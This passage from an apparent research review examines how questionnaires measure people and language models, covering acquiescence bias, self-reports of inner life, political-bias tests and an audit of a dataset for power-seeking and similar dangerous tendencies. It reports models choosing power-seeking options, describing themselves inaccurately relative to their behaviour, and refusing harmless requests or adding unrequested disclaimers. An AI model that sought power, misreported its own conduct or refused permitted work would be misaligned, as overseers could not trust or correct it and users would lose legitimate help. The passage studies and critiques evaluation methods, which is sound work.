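| Person | Rejects beneficial harm | Rejects pointless harm | *U* (concern for outcomes) | *D* (aversion to harm) |
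|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 90% | .40 | .83 |
| Ben | 50% | 55% | .05 | .53 |

Anna and Ben look equally utilitarian in the usual dilemmas, but only Anna's approval depends much on whether anyone benefits. Conway and colleagues replicated many of Kahane's correlations using the usual scores. When they measured aversion to harm and concern for outcomes separately, antisocial traits were associated with lower aversion to harm, not with greater concern for outcomes. Concern for outcomes was related to wanting to minimise harm.

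This is a good defence of a better method, but it largely concedes the objection to the old one. People can approve of sacrificing one person to save five out of concern for the five or indifference to the one, so their approval doesn't show which motive they have. The comparison of philosophers doesn't remove the problem, because the same answer can reflect utilitarian theory in people who have studied it and something else in people who haven't. The estimates of *U* and *D* also depend on the assumption that someone with neither motive approves of harm. In 2018 Kahane and other colleagues published a scale that measures willingness to cause harm for a good end separately from impartial concern for others.

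In process dissociation, researchers remove one possible reason for an answer and see whether the answer changes, rather than asking people for their reasons. But they must think of the reason in advance and write a second set of items that differs only in removing it.

### Simulated respondents

Item writers find it hard to think of unintended reasons for an answer, so some researchers have given the task to language models. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (Lim, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "mediators" to mean factors that lead people with the same trait to answer differently. For example, an extravert who already has plenty of friends may disagree with "I like attending social events".

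Lim and colleagues screen items for a trait by first having a model list characteristics that might keep people's answers from reflecting that trait. They then create 500 simulated respondents, each a prompt that states how highly the person values the trait, gives a few biographical details and includes one of the listed characteristics. For example, a simulated respondent who values conscientiousness might also be learning to welcome disruptions to their routine. The model answers every candidate item and every item of an established questionnaire as each person would, twice, with the answer options in opposite orders.

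The researchers score each candidate item by the rank correlation between its simulated answers and the simulated totals on the established questionnaire for the same trait, and they keep the items with the highest scores. To test the selection, they gave the same items to 307 people in four surveys and calculated the same correlations from the human answers. The table gives the average human correlation for the items each method selected.

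| How items were selected | Big Five personality traits | Basic values | Character strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | .55 | .26 | .49 |
| Direct ratings by a language model | .60 | .33 | .56 |
| Simulation without mediators | .59 | .33 | .50 |
| Simulation with mediators, best version | .63 | .35 | .59 |
| Best possible selection | .69 | .43 | .66 |

The simulation's selection was better than 99 per cent of all possible selections from the pool for personality, 87 per cent for values and 88 per cent for character strengths. This is useful for narrowing a large pool, but the improvement over asking a model to rate the items was only .02 to .03. The best way of generating mediators also differed between questionnaires. The method that worked best for personality did worse on values than simulation without mediators, and a researcher with no human data would not have known which to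 choose.

Lim and colleagues' method ranks candidate items highly when mediators and biographical details affect them in the same way as the established items. If the established items share an unintended reason for agreement, a candidate with the same fault will also rank highly. The human test can't detect this, because it uses the same established items as its standard. Lim and colleagues present the method as a search for items that measure a trait robustly whatever the mediator, but the calculation doesn't quite do that. All 500 simulated respondents value the trait highly, so a perfectly robust item might get the same answer from all of them, which would leave no correlation to calculate.

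Lim and colleagues recommend that people inspect the selected items before using them. The simulation costs far less than a survey, and its list of mediators could be as useful as its ranking. Three psychology graduate students rated a sample of the mediators for realism, and the average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5. An interviewer could use such a list to find out which of the imagined reasons real respondents have.

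## Why a language model agrees or disagrees

Researchers give questionnaires to language models to simulate human respondents, but also to learn about the models themselves. They then report, for example, that one model is conscientious or that another has the values of Protestant Europe. In doing so, they assume that the construct being measured produced the answers, as they would when interpreting a person's score. But a model's answers can have unintended causes, including some that also affect people's answers and some that affect only models.

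### One item, one number

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To give the model an item, the researcher writes a prompt with the questionnaire's instructions, the item, the numbered options and a request to reply with a single number. Researchers often start a new conversation for each item so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

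Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of .05, .10, .20, .45 and .20. A researcher who always takes the most probable option will record a 4. One who samples an answer from these probabilities will get a 4 in 45 per cent of runs. A third researcher might read the probabilities directly and use them to calculate a weighted average of the options, 3.65.

The five numbers may also have a low combined probability. If a model gives 70 per cent to words that begin a refusal, such as "As an AI", at most 30 per cent is left for the numbers. Many researchers use software that permits only valid options, which returns a number even when the model would usually have refused. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities did not match the answers models wrote out in full, and that refusals of sensitive questions were a major reason.

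### High numbers and low numbers

Differences between language models' answers can come mostly from a habit of agreeing whatever the item says, while a similar habit in people is mostly a nuisance. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the same 300 personality items that 20,993 people had answered, and treated each model as one respondent. Ten were proprietary and 46 were open-weight (anyone can download and run them).

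Respondents' averages on forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" should correlate negatively with their averages on reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool" if neuroticism drives the answers, but positively if respondents differ mainly in whether they favour high or low numbers.

| Trait | Correlation in 56 models | Correlation in 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
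| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

Under the model of balanced keying, these correlations also give the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

share from bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, that share was 84 per cent in models and 9 per cent in people. Across the five traits, it ranged from 81 to 90 per cent in models and from 9 to 16 per cent in people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed between +.55 and +.74 without them.

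The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten proprietary models. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relationship between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait.

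This bias makes poor scales look consistent. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality traits and compared the share of reversed items in each measure with how strongly its items correlated with each other. The correlation between the two was −.95 among models and −.41 among people. For models, Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96 on measures where all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, but around zero or below on balanced measures.

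Alpha can be negative because scores on the two halves of a balanced scale can correlate negatively across models. If one model marks 5 for every item and another marks 2, they score 5 and 2 on the forward-keyed items but 1 and 4 on the reversed items after recoding. Choices between lotteries have the same problem, since a model that tends to pick option B will look risk-seeking when B is the gamble and cautious when A is.

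Meyer and colleagues could not say what causes the bias. Training a model to please its users might make it agree too much, but some of these models tended to choose low numbers. A tendency to give flattering answers doesn't explain the bias either, because with balanced keying it becomes part of the trait score. The result was similar when the researchers left out reversed items containing a negation.

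Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded instead that models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. Braun asked five models 3,394 questions in English, mostly about legal texts, in several wordings. In a neutral wording, for example, the models had to choose whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other wordings were "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

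For the "disagree" wording, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of "Void" answers to the neutral question. But a "no" to this wording means that the clause is valid, so the comparison matches "valid" answers against "void" ones. Comparing the opposite wordings with each other is simpler. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of them, and therefore says "yes" half the time.

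| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | "Yes" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By Braun's own counts, four of the five models answered "yes" too often and the fifth was nearly balanced. Braun is right that the wording changed the answers a great deal, but the evidence for a general tendency to answer "no" is weak.

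### Claims to an inner life

A person who rejects the statement "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" is probably reporting that they stay fairly calm, but a language model may reject it because its developers trained it not to claim feelings. Such a model would also reject "I often feel joyful". A researcher who scored both answers as if a person had given them would conclude that the model was emotionally stable and seldom joyful.

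Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for such patterns in the answers of 50 models to 45 human questionnaires. The questionnaires covered topics from anxiety to religion and included the meaningless "gavagai" scale. The researchers scored each model on each questionnaire, then calculated the first principal component, the weighted total of these scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 47.1 per cent of the variation, and the next component added only 12.0 per cent. A model's scores for empathy, mindfulness and need for certainty therefore partly measured the same thing.

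The researchers repeated the questionnaires with different instructions. The neutral prompt did not say who was answering, while the human-simulation prompt told the model to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. If models differ mainly in whether they apply descriptions of experience to themselves, their answers should be more alike when they describe somebody else.

The variance between models on a typical item was about 61 per cent lower when the models were asked to simulate a human than under the neutral prompt. One of the largest reductions was on an item about hearing a voice in the "mind's ear" when reading, where the variance was 13 times as great under the neutral prompt. Plisiecki and colleagues scored the models' neutral answers by giving most weight to items with large reductions, and these scores correlated at .864 with the principal component.

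However, asking for a typical person's answers could make answers to any item more alike. The reduction was even larger for "Is persistent, works until the task is finished", which has little to do with inner experience. Plisiecki and colleagues checked that the pattern across items was more than a uniform narrowing of the answers, but that doesn't show that inner experience distinguishes the items.

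Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much each item concerned inner life and how good agreeing with it would make someone look (social desirability). Models with high scores on the component tended to give higher answers to items about inner life and lower answers to socially desirable items. In a regression that included all the ratings, social desirability had the larger standardised coefficient (−.41, compared with +.23 for inner life).

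Together the six ratings explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component, so most of that variation is still unexplained. The figure describes differences between items, not differences between models.

Part of the remainder may come from how the answers were numbered. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations came from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which in its standard form uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers analysed these numbers without reversing them, models that seemed to reject "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit" were accepting it. The component would then be closer to a willingness to claim experience than it appears.

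*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, divided the component into two scales of 24 items. One covers distress, flaws and loss of control, and the other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The quarter of models with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress items at .19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, but at .47 when simulating a person. The highest quarter hardly changed, from .54 to .58. The low scorers could evidently endorse distress items more strongly but did not do so when answering as themselves.

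The follow-up also compared 67 open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Warmth scores rose in 62 of them, and the average change across all 67 was an increase of .20. Distress scores changed little on average but changed a lot in some models, falling from .47 to .08 in one made by Qwen. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models can't follow a chat format before post-training. The researchers had to force them to answer with numbers, while the post-trained models answered in a chat and could refuse.

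Models' denials of experience also depend on the prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models from three families described experiences after a prompt about their own ongoing processing, though they otherwise tended to give standard disclaimers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't use a model's denials as evidence about its experience when they know developers trained the model to make them. By the same reasoning, warmth that post-training adds to almost every model is poor evidence that a particular model is warm.

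### Recognising the construct

People can often guess what a personality item is about, but few have read the scoring manual. A language model may have learned from the questionnaire itself and from many papers that use it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. The models were almost perfect at matching items to the traits they measure, with an average F1 of .94 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). When the researchers hid an item's key word, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time.

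Han and colleagues also asked the models to produce a particular score on each item. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss the target by 1.73 points on average. The models missed by 0.45, and GPT-5 by 0.10. Some of this ability is ordinary reading comprehension, since anyone with a list of the five traits could match "is talkative" to extraversion. But it is enough for a model to answer consistently without having the trait.

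*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens. The researchers gave eight open-weight models questionnaires about values and personality, then measured the same constructs without asking the models to describe themselves. The second measurement used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had completed questionnaires and rated how close such replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted as benevolent if people who valued benevolence tended to identify with it.

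Song and colleagues then based a model's benevolence score on the probabilities it assigned to the benevolent replies. Long replies have lower probabilities than short ones, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They repeated the analysis with an average per token, and the main result held.

Models' answers to two questionnaires about values put the ten values in a similar order, with an average correlation of .74, and the correlation between two personality questionnaires was .77. The correlations between questionnaires and replies were only .11 to .31. The construct an item belonged to explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's questionnaire answers about values and 49 per cent in those about personality, but among the replies it explained no more than random grouping would.

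The replies are a less sensitive measure even for people. When Song and colleagues replaced the models' probabilities with people's ratings, the values explained 8.4 per cent of the variation, against 2.3 per cent expected by chance. The models' result should therefore be compared with about 8 per cent rather than 53. It is still lower, but the gap is much smaller.

The models could usually tell which construct a questionnaire item measured (average F1 between .69 and .83), but they almost never could for the replies (average F1 of .09). Song and colleagues tested whether recognizing the construct made the models' answers consistent by rewriting 84 questionnaire items to hide it. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and "tends to be lazy" became "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear".

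| Questionnaire | Recognition (F1), original | Rewritten | Variation explained by construct, original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (44 items) | .85 | .68 | 49% | 24% |
| Values (40 items) | .70 | .63 | 53% | 43% |

The structure of the answers weakened in all eight models for personality and in five of the eight for values. The result for values could be due to chance, but the rewritten items also hid values less well than personality. A comparison of four models with and without instruction tuning, a form of post-training, supports the same explanation. Tuning raised the variation explained by values from 42 to 61 per cent on the original items but left it at 45 per cent on the rewritten ones.

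The rewritten items are less recognisable than the originals, and they also describe single habits, so people would probably answer them less consistently too. Many also presuppose a human body and household. For example, "Can be tense" became an item about a clenched jaw and tight shoulders. A model that says it has no body might reject both this item and the one about laundry for that reason, although they are meant to measure different traits. Giving the rewritten items to people would show how much consistency is lost when respondents do have bodies and households.

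### Refusals and reworded questions

Refusals cause the most trouble in questionnaires about contested values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten items from surveys that researchers use to map the values of countries. They used 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent, and also repeated one version ten times. For each model and item, they calculated:

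noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across instructions) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. This was true of 49 of the 117 combinations the researchers could score. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map of cultures, about the distance between some countries.

The ratio divides the spread of a model's answers by the difference between models, so it can be high because the model's answers are erratic or because all the models answer alike. On a ten-point item, a model whose answers have a total spread of 0.3 is quite steady, but its ratio is 1.5 if the models differ by only 0.2. A low median ratio can also hide a model whose answers change often. The item on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of only .57, partly because four models always gave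 the highest answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of the 29 other versions.

Three further combinations of model and item had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Llama 3.1-8B declined the items on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, declined the item on national pride. Counting a refusal as an answer that never varies would have made these the most reliable results in the study. Leaving the items out is better, but they are among those that distinguish cultures most. Without them, Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model on the map.

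AceGPT sometimes refused to answer the survey's question about how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded item had the highest median ratio of the ten, 1.45, which made it the least reliable. When they restored the original wording, its median fell to .95, and the abortion item became the least reliable at 1.38. They concluded that rewording an item for convenience can move unreliability elsewhere instead of removing it.

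The figures support only part of this conclusion. The rewording clearly mattered for the item about God, whose highest ratio fell from 7.31 to 3.16 when the original wording was restored. A question about God's "role" is also vaguer than one about God's importance. But 1.38 is only slightly below 1.45, so the abortion item may have been the second least reliable all along and become the least reliable when the item about God improved.

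### Wrong questionnaires or no stable dispositions?

Meyer and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for results like these. Questionnaires designed for humans may not suit language models. For example, an item about enjoying parties doesn't suit a respondent that can't go to one. Alternatively, models may have no stable dispositions for any questionnaire to measure.

Models differ in some consistent ways, which favours the first explanation. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, analysed models' ratings of words on 14 dimensions. After they separated out what the models agreed on and each model's tendency to rate high or low, 4.8 to 34.0 per cent of the variation was specific to particular models. The scales for distress and warmth, which researchers developed from models' own answers, were also reliable by the usual standards. Versions that shared no wording correlated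 .84, and scores eight months apart correlated .93.

Those figures are less impressive than they would be for people. A person changes in eight months, but a model stays the same unless its developer changes it. Only 4 of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, and Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that a scale with so few reversed items will look consistent whatever it measures. The tendency to agree with every item correlated about .6 with the raw scores.

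Changing the prompt is a harder test. When the researchers asked models to answer about their own functional equivalents of human states, the scores correlated with those from the neutral prompt at .60 for distress and .43 for warmth. The models' ranking was therefore stable over time but depended a good deal on the prompt. This could mean that models have no settled way of describing themselves, or that the two prompts were about different things.

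Models may also have stable dispositions that are nearly the same. If every developer trained its assistant to be equally agreeable, the models would not differ in agreeableness, and bias would account for all the variation between them even though the agreeableness was real. The rise in warmth in 62 of 67 models fits this idea. However, most of Meyer and colleagues' models scored near the midpoint on every trait once the researchers had removed the bias. This is evidence against the idea, because a uniformly agreeable group should have scored high on agreeableness.

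The mixture of causes probably depends on which models are tested. Meyer and colleagues mostly tested open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and bias towards one end of the scale dominated the answers. Plisiecki and colleagues tested more of the large commercial models, in which that bias is weaker, and found a pattern that comes more from how developers train models to present themselves. None of these studies combined balanced items suited to a language model, hidden constructs and several different prompts, so they can't show how much of a stable disposition would remain without the other causes.

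## What AI questionnaire scores can and cannot tell us

Researchers and journalists often describe a language model as left-wing, fair-minded or hungry for power based on its questionnaire scores. Many studies of political bias in AI, for example, rely on the Political Compass Test. Such descriptions imply how the model will behave outside the questionnaire, which a score alone can't establish.

### The Political Compass Test

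The test has been on a public website since 2001. Respondents answer "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" to each of 62 statements, and the site returns two coordinates between −10 and +10. One runs from economic left to right, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

The site does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and finding the weights that would produce the returned coordinates. Weights fitted to 322 of the sets predicted the coordinates for the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

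Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one. The remaining statement, about monopolies in a free market, counts towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, but the social coordinate by 0.47. The weights differ because both axes have to span 20 points, and 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 both come to about 20. As a result, an economic answer given for an unintended reason typically distorts its coordinate more than twice as much as a social one does.

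One of the statements is "There is now a worrying fusion of information and entertainment." People with very different politics could agree with it:

- A socialist may blame media owners who chase advertising money.
- A religious conservative may think that television makes serious matters trivial.
- A libertarian may suspect governments of hiding propaganda in light programmes.
- An authoritarian may want the state to make broadcasters carry proper news.

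Any of them could also disagree, perhaps because comedy programmes inform people who would never watch the news, or because newspapers mixed news and entertainment long before television. But only the statement about monopolies has no weight, so agreeing with this one must move everybody in the same direction along one of the axes. Thurstone and Chave might well have removed this statement under their criterion of irrelevance.

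A single statement can't distort a result much, since none moves a coordinate by more than 1.38 points. But some mismatches between the reasons for answers and how they are scored may affect many statements at once. Debevc and colleagues asked eight models to answer in various political roles, including an authoritarian leftist. When the seven larger models played this role, 74 per cent of their answers to economic statements pointed left, as requested, but only 48 per cent of their answers to social statements pointed in the authoritarian direction, where chance would give 50 per cent.

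The models' written explanations suggest one possible reason. In this role, a model rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The test counts that rejection as libertarian, but a real authoritarian socialist might well give the same answer for the same reason. We can't tell from the coordinates whether the model played the part correctly and was scored wrongly, or failed to play the part.

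### Scores near the centre

A coordinate near zero can reflect moderate views, but a respondent who ignores the statements would also be expected to score near zero. Debevc and colleagues gave each model the test in 300 versions per role, varying the language, instructions and order of the options, among other things. Averaging over these versions cancels out any tendency to choose a particular position or option number.

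The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre in every role without being moderate. Even with no role, it gave one of the two "strongly" answers to more than three quarters of the statements. Half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left and half away from it, so they cancelled out. Larger models moved away from the centre partly because they were better at responding to the statements, which doesn't necessarily make them more committed.

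In a study that uses only one version of the test, a meaningless habit, such as always picking the first option, can also look like a political position. Agreement counts towards the left on nine economic statements and towards the right on the other nine, but on the social statements it counts in one direction on 12 and in the other on 31. A model that always picked the first option would score zero on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis.

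### What moves the coordinates

In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues published an influential criticism of how researchers were using the Political Compass Test. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that Röttger's team found that models changed their answers when forced to choose one of the options, and changed them again after small paraphrases or when allowed to answer freely.

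Kamal and colleagues then tested how further training affects the scores. They trained four small models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks, such as summarising texts. They collected 2,693 completed tests from the original and retrained models. Training on neutral text changed the score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and training on political text did so in 24.

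These counts don't show the size or direction of the changes, so political text may still have moved some models further. But they show that a model's score can change after training on material with no political content. Kamal and colleagues contrast this with humans. People's answers can change when a question is framed differently, as the Roper poll on the Holocaust showed, although Kamal and colleagues say they do not. A more reasonable contrast is that few people would change their politics after reading neutral text such as mathematical formulae.

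*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that political answers have a common source inside a model. When the researchers trained models to give right-leaning answers about one topic, such as race, the models' answers about other topics, such as the economy, also shifted. They identified neurons whose activity differed between left-trained and right-trained versions of a model on all six topics studied. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original model moved its free-text answers to the right across topics.

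The total score on a political scale is meaningful only if the answers share a common cause like this one. However, Zhang and colleagues found these neurons by comparing models they had trained to be partisan, so the neurons may explain much less of what an ordinary model says.

The language of the test also affects scores. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions, four times each. In both Spanish and French, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings, depending on the axis, were the reverse of those in English. Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five in English, at −4.87, and the most left-wing in Spanish, at −6.59.

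A faulty official translation doesn't explain the general pattern of score shifts between languages. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used new machine translations, the shifts correlated at .94 or more with the original ones. Individual results were less robust. GPT-3.5's score moved 2.1 points to the right between English and Spanish with the official wording, but did not move when the researchers paraphrased both versions. A different political test also produced shifts between languages, but not always in the same models or directions.

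### Free answers and the case for the test

One alternative is to let models answer in their own words, as they usually do. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared free answers with multiple choice on ten contested topics. They wrote their own questions, worded to favour one side or the other, instead of using the Political Compass. Across seven open-weight models, answers in the two formats correlated at .58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6 per cent of cases. That agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem, because if both formats put 75 per cent of answers on the same side but were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

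Free answers were less sensitive to loaded words. Replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", or making a similar change, reversed the side a model took in 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 per cent of free-text pairs. But loaded assumptions, such as a mention of the pressure immigration puts on public services, affected free answers more than multiple-choice ones in eight of the ten models tested. Free answers also need scoring. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three of the ten tested models as judges. With only one judge, the 9.8 per cent figure would have been between 7.8 and 20.5 per cent, depending on the model used.

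There is still a case for using the Political Compass. All five models in the study of three languages scored as economically left-wing every time, and 14 of the 15 placements were libertarian. In the study by Debevc and colleagues, changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but assigning a political role could move it much further. One model with 12 billion parameters scored −2.7 on the economic axis without a role, +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.4 as a Marxist, differences that a respondent ignoring the statements could not have produced.

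Scores averaged over many versions of the test can show roughly where a model's answers fall and reveal large changes, but they are a poor way to rank models that are a point or two apart.

### A pool of 24,500 questions

Researchers who think 62 statements are too few can use much larger sets. In 2022 Anthropic published a dataset of about 24,500 multiple-choice questions for detecting dangerous tendencies in AI systems. It has 16 categories, including desire for power, desire for wealth and willingness to cooperate with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest.

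In 2024 researchers audited the dataset by comparing models' answers to the human-written and model-written questions. If both sets measured the same tendency equally well, the results should have been similar, but they differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was in Haiku's answers about power. It chose the power-seeking option in 25 per cent of the human-written questions and 88 per cent of the model-written ones.

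The auditors found many possible causes. Some answer options contained hints, in one case "DON'T PICK THIS". Some questions appeared ten times or more, and others had options but no question. All of the human-written questions and none of the model-written ones ended with the word "Answer". The two kinds differed so much in content and style that a simple classifier could tell them apart with 99 per cent accuracy.

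The auditors also found that some categories, including the one about power, had completely reversed answer keys. A reversed key on one side of the comparison could produce most of a gap like Haiku's, because a true rate of 12 per cent would appear as 88.

To narrow the gap, the auditors had newer models write fresh questions. They gave these models better examples, asked them to explain each question's purpose before writing it, and varied the kind of scenario. Another model graded the questions, and the auditors threw out any that scored below 7 out of 10. They also extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the models to write about those. The gap then fell to 2 or 3 points.

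That agreement doesn't show that either set measures power-seeking. The new questions matched the old ones partly because the auditors had steered them towards the same topics. The auditors dropped this step from their final version because they saw no reason to treat the human-written questions as the standard. The grading model had given those questions the lowest average score, 7.2, compared with 8.1 for the original model-written ones.

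The problem became visible only when someone compared questions from different sources. If the questions were spread evenly, each category had about 510 human-written and 1,020 model-written ones, enough to estimate Haiku's two rates to within about 4 and 2 points respectively. Averaging over more questions does not remove a fault that the questions share, so a researcher using either set alone would have had a precise answer and no reason to doubt it.

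The auditors proposed a further check called limit testing. They told a model to answer each question as a maximally power-seeking system would, then as a minimally power-seeking one. A question that gets the same answer both times can't distinguish the two kinds of system. Different answers show that the model understands which answer is more power-seeking, but not that its normal answer reflects what it would do.

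### What counts as a sample

Researchers can easily overstate their evidence because they can give the same model a questionnaire thousands of times. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 300 items to 25 models 30 times each. This produced 750 completed questionnaires, but Contreras treated them as coming from 25 respondents because repeated runs of one model are not independent.

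Whether we count 25 respondents or 750 makes a large difference. Suppose two traits correlate .40 across the models. With 25 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .01 to .69. With 750, it would run from .34 to .46, making an uncertain finding look firmly established. Even 25 slightly overstates the number of independent respondents, because models from the same company share training data and methods.

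The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. A researcher describing a single model needs many items and many versions of the prompt, but no other models, whereas claiming that models with one trait tend to have another requires testing many models. The 2,693 tests that Kamal and colleagues collected therefore provide a lot of information about four models and their retrained versions, but little about models in general.

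Some researchers give one model many invented personas and treat these as a population. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, point out that the results may then depend on the choice of personas. They treated each model as an individual, but thought it unclear what a proper sample of models would look like, so they did not calculate Cronbach's alpha or run a factor analysis. Both methods assume a sample of individuals who differ in meaningful ways.

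### Comparing answers with behaviour

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of .47. The researchers took this as confirming the expected relationships, but with 17 models a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

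Reversing the order of the answer options was a harder test. Afterwards, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items.

The researchers then compared the scores of 16 of the models with their behaviour in three tasks:

- For sexism, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph. The researchers counted words that recommendation letters tend to use more for one sex, such as "brilliant" or "caring".
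- For racism, each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who said they were white or Black. The researchers compared how prosperous the recommended areas were.
- For morality, each model gave advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

The questionnaire scores did not predict how the models behaved. Correlations were weakly positive at best, and those for sexism and racism were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way.

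This is strong evidence against using the questionnaires to certify a model as harmless, but the negative correlations are harder to interpret. In the housing task, the gap in prosperity between areas recommended to white and Black users was almost zero for Gemma 3 1B and 2.4 for the largest Gemma 3 model. For Qwen 2.5, it was 0.9 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest. A very small model may treat everyone alike because it has learned too little about the neighbourhoods to discriminate. Larger models have learned more about cities and about which answers to a racism questionnaire are acceptable, and that alone could produce a negative correlation.

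The measure of sexism has a more basic flaw. Its list of "communal" words, which are supposed to be typical of letters about women, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". "Her work" in a letter about Kelly therefore adds to the communal count, while "his work" in a letter about Joseph does not. A model that wrote identical letters apart from the pronouns would still score as sexist, so behavioural measures need the same scrutiny as questionnaire items.

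These questionnaires were also written for people, so they might fail because models differ in other ways. Contreras tested this possibility with items about what models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers formed five factors with alphas of at least .93. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-text replies to 20 ordinary prompts. For the same five traits, 151 people rated 300 of the replies and three language models rated all 2,500.

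| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to that behavior. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, although the models' descriptions of their own wordiness correlated only weakly (.12) with the number of words they wrote.

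The human ratings were not perfectly reliable, so even an ideal questionnaire could have correlated only .55 to .78 with them. The observed average correlation was still far below that range. With 25 models, the result for any single trait is uncertain, but the average is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18. A larger set of prompts might reveal some traits better, since only four of the 20 prompts targeted each trait.

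Questionnaire scores for responsiveness correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same trait. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against the AI ratings might have declared the scale valid. Contreras suggests that post-training may teach models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.

### Replacing human tests or repairing them

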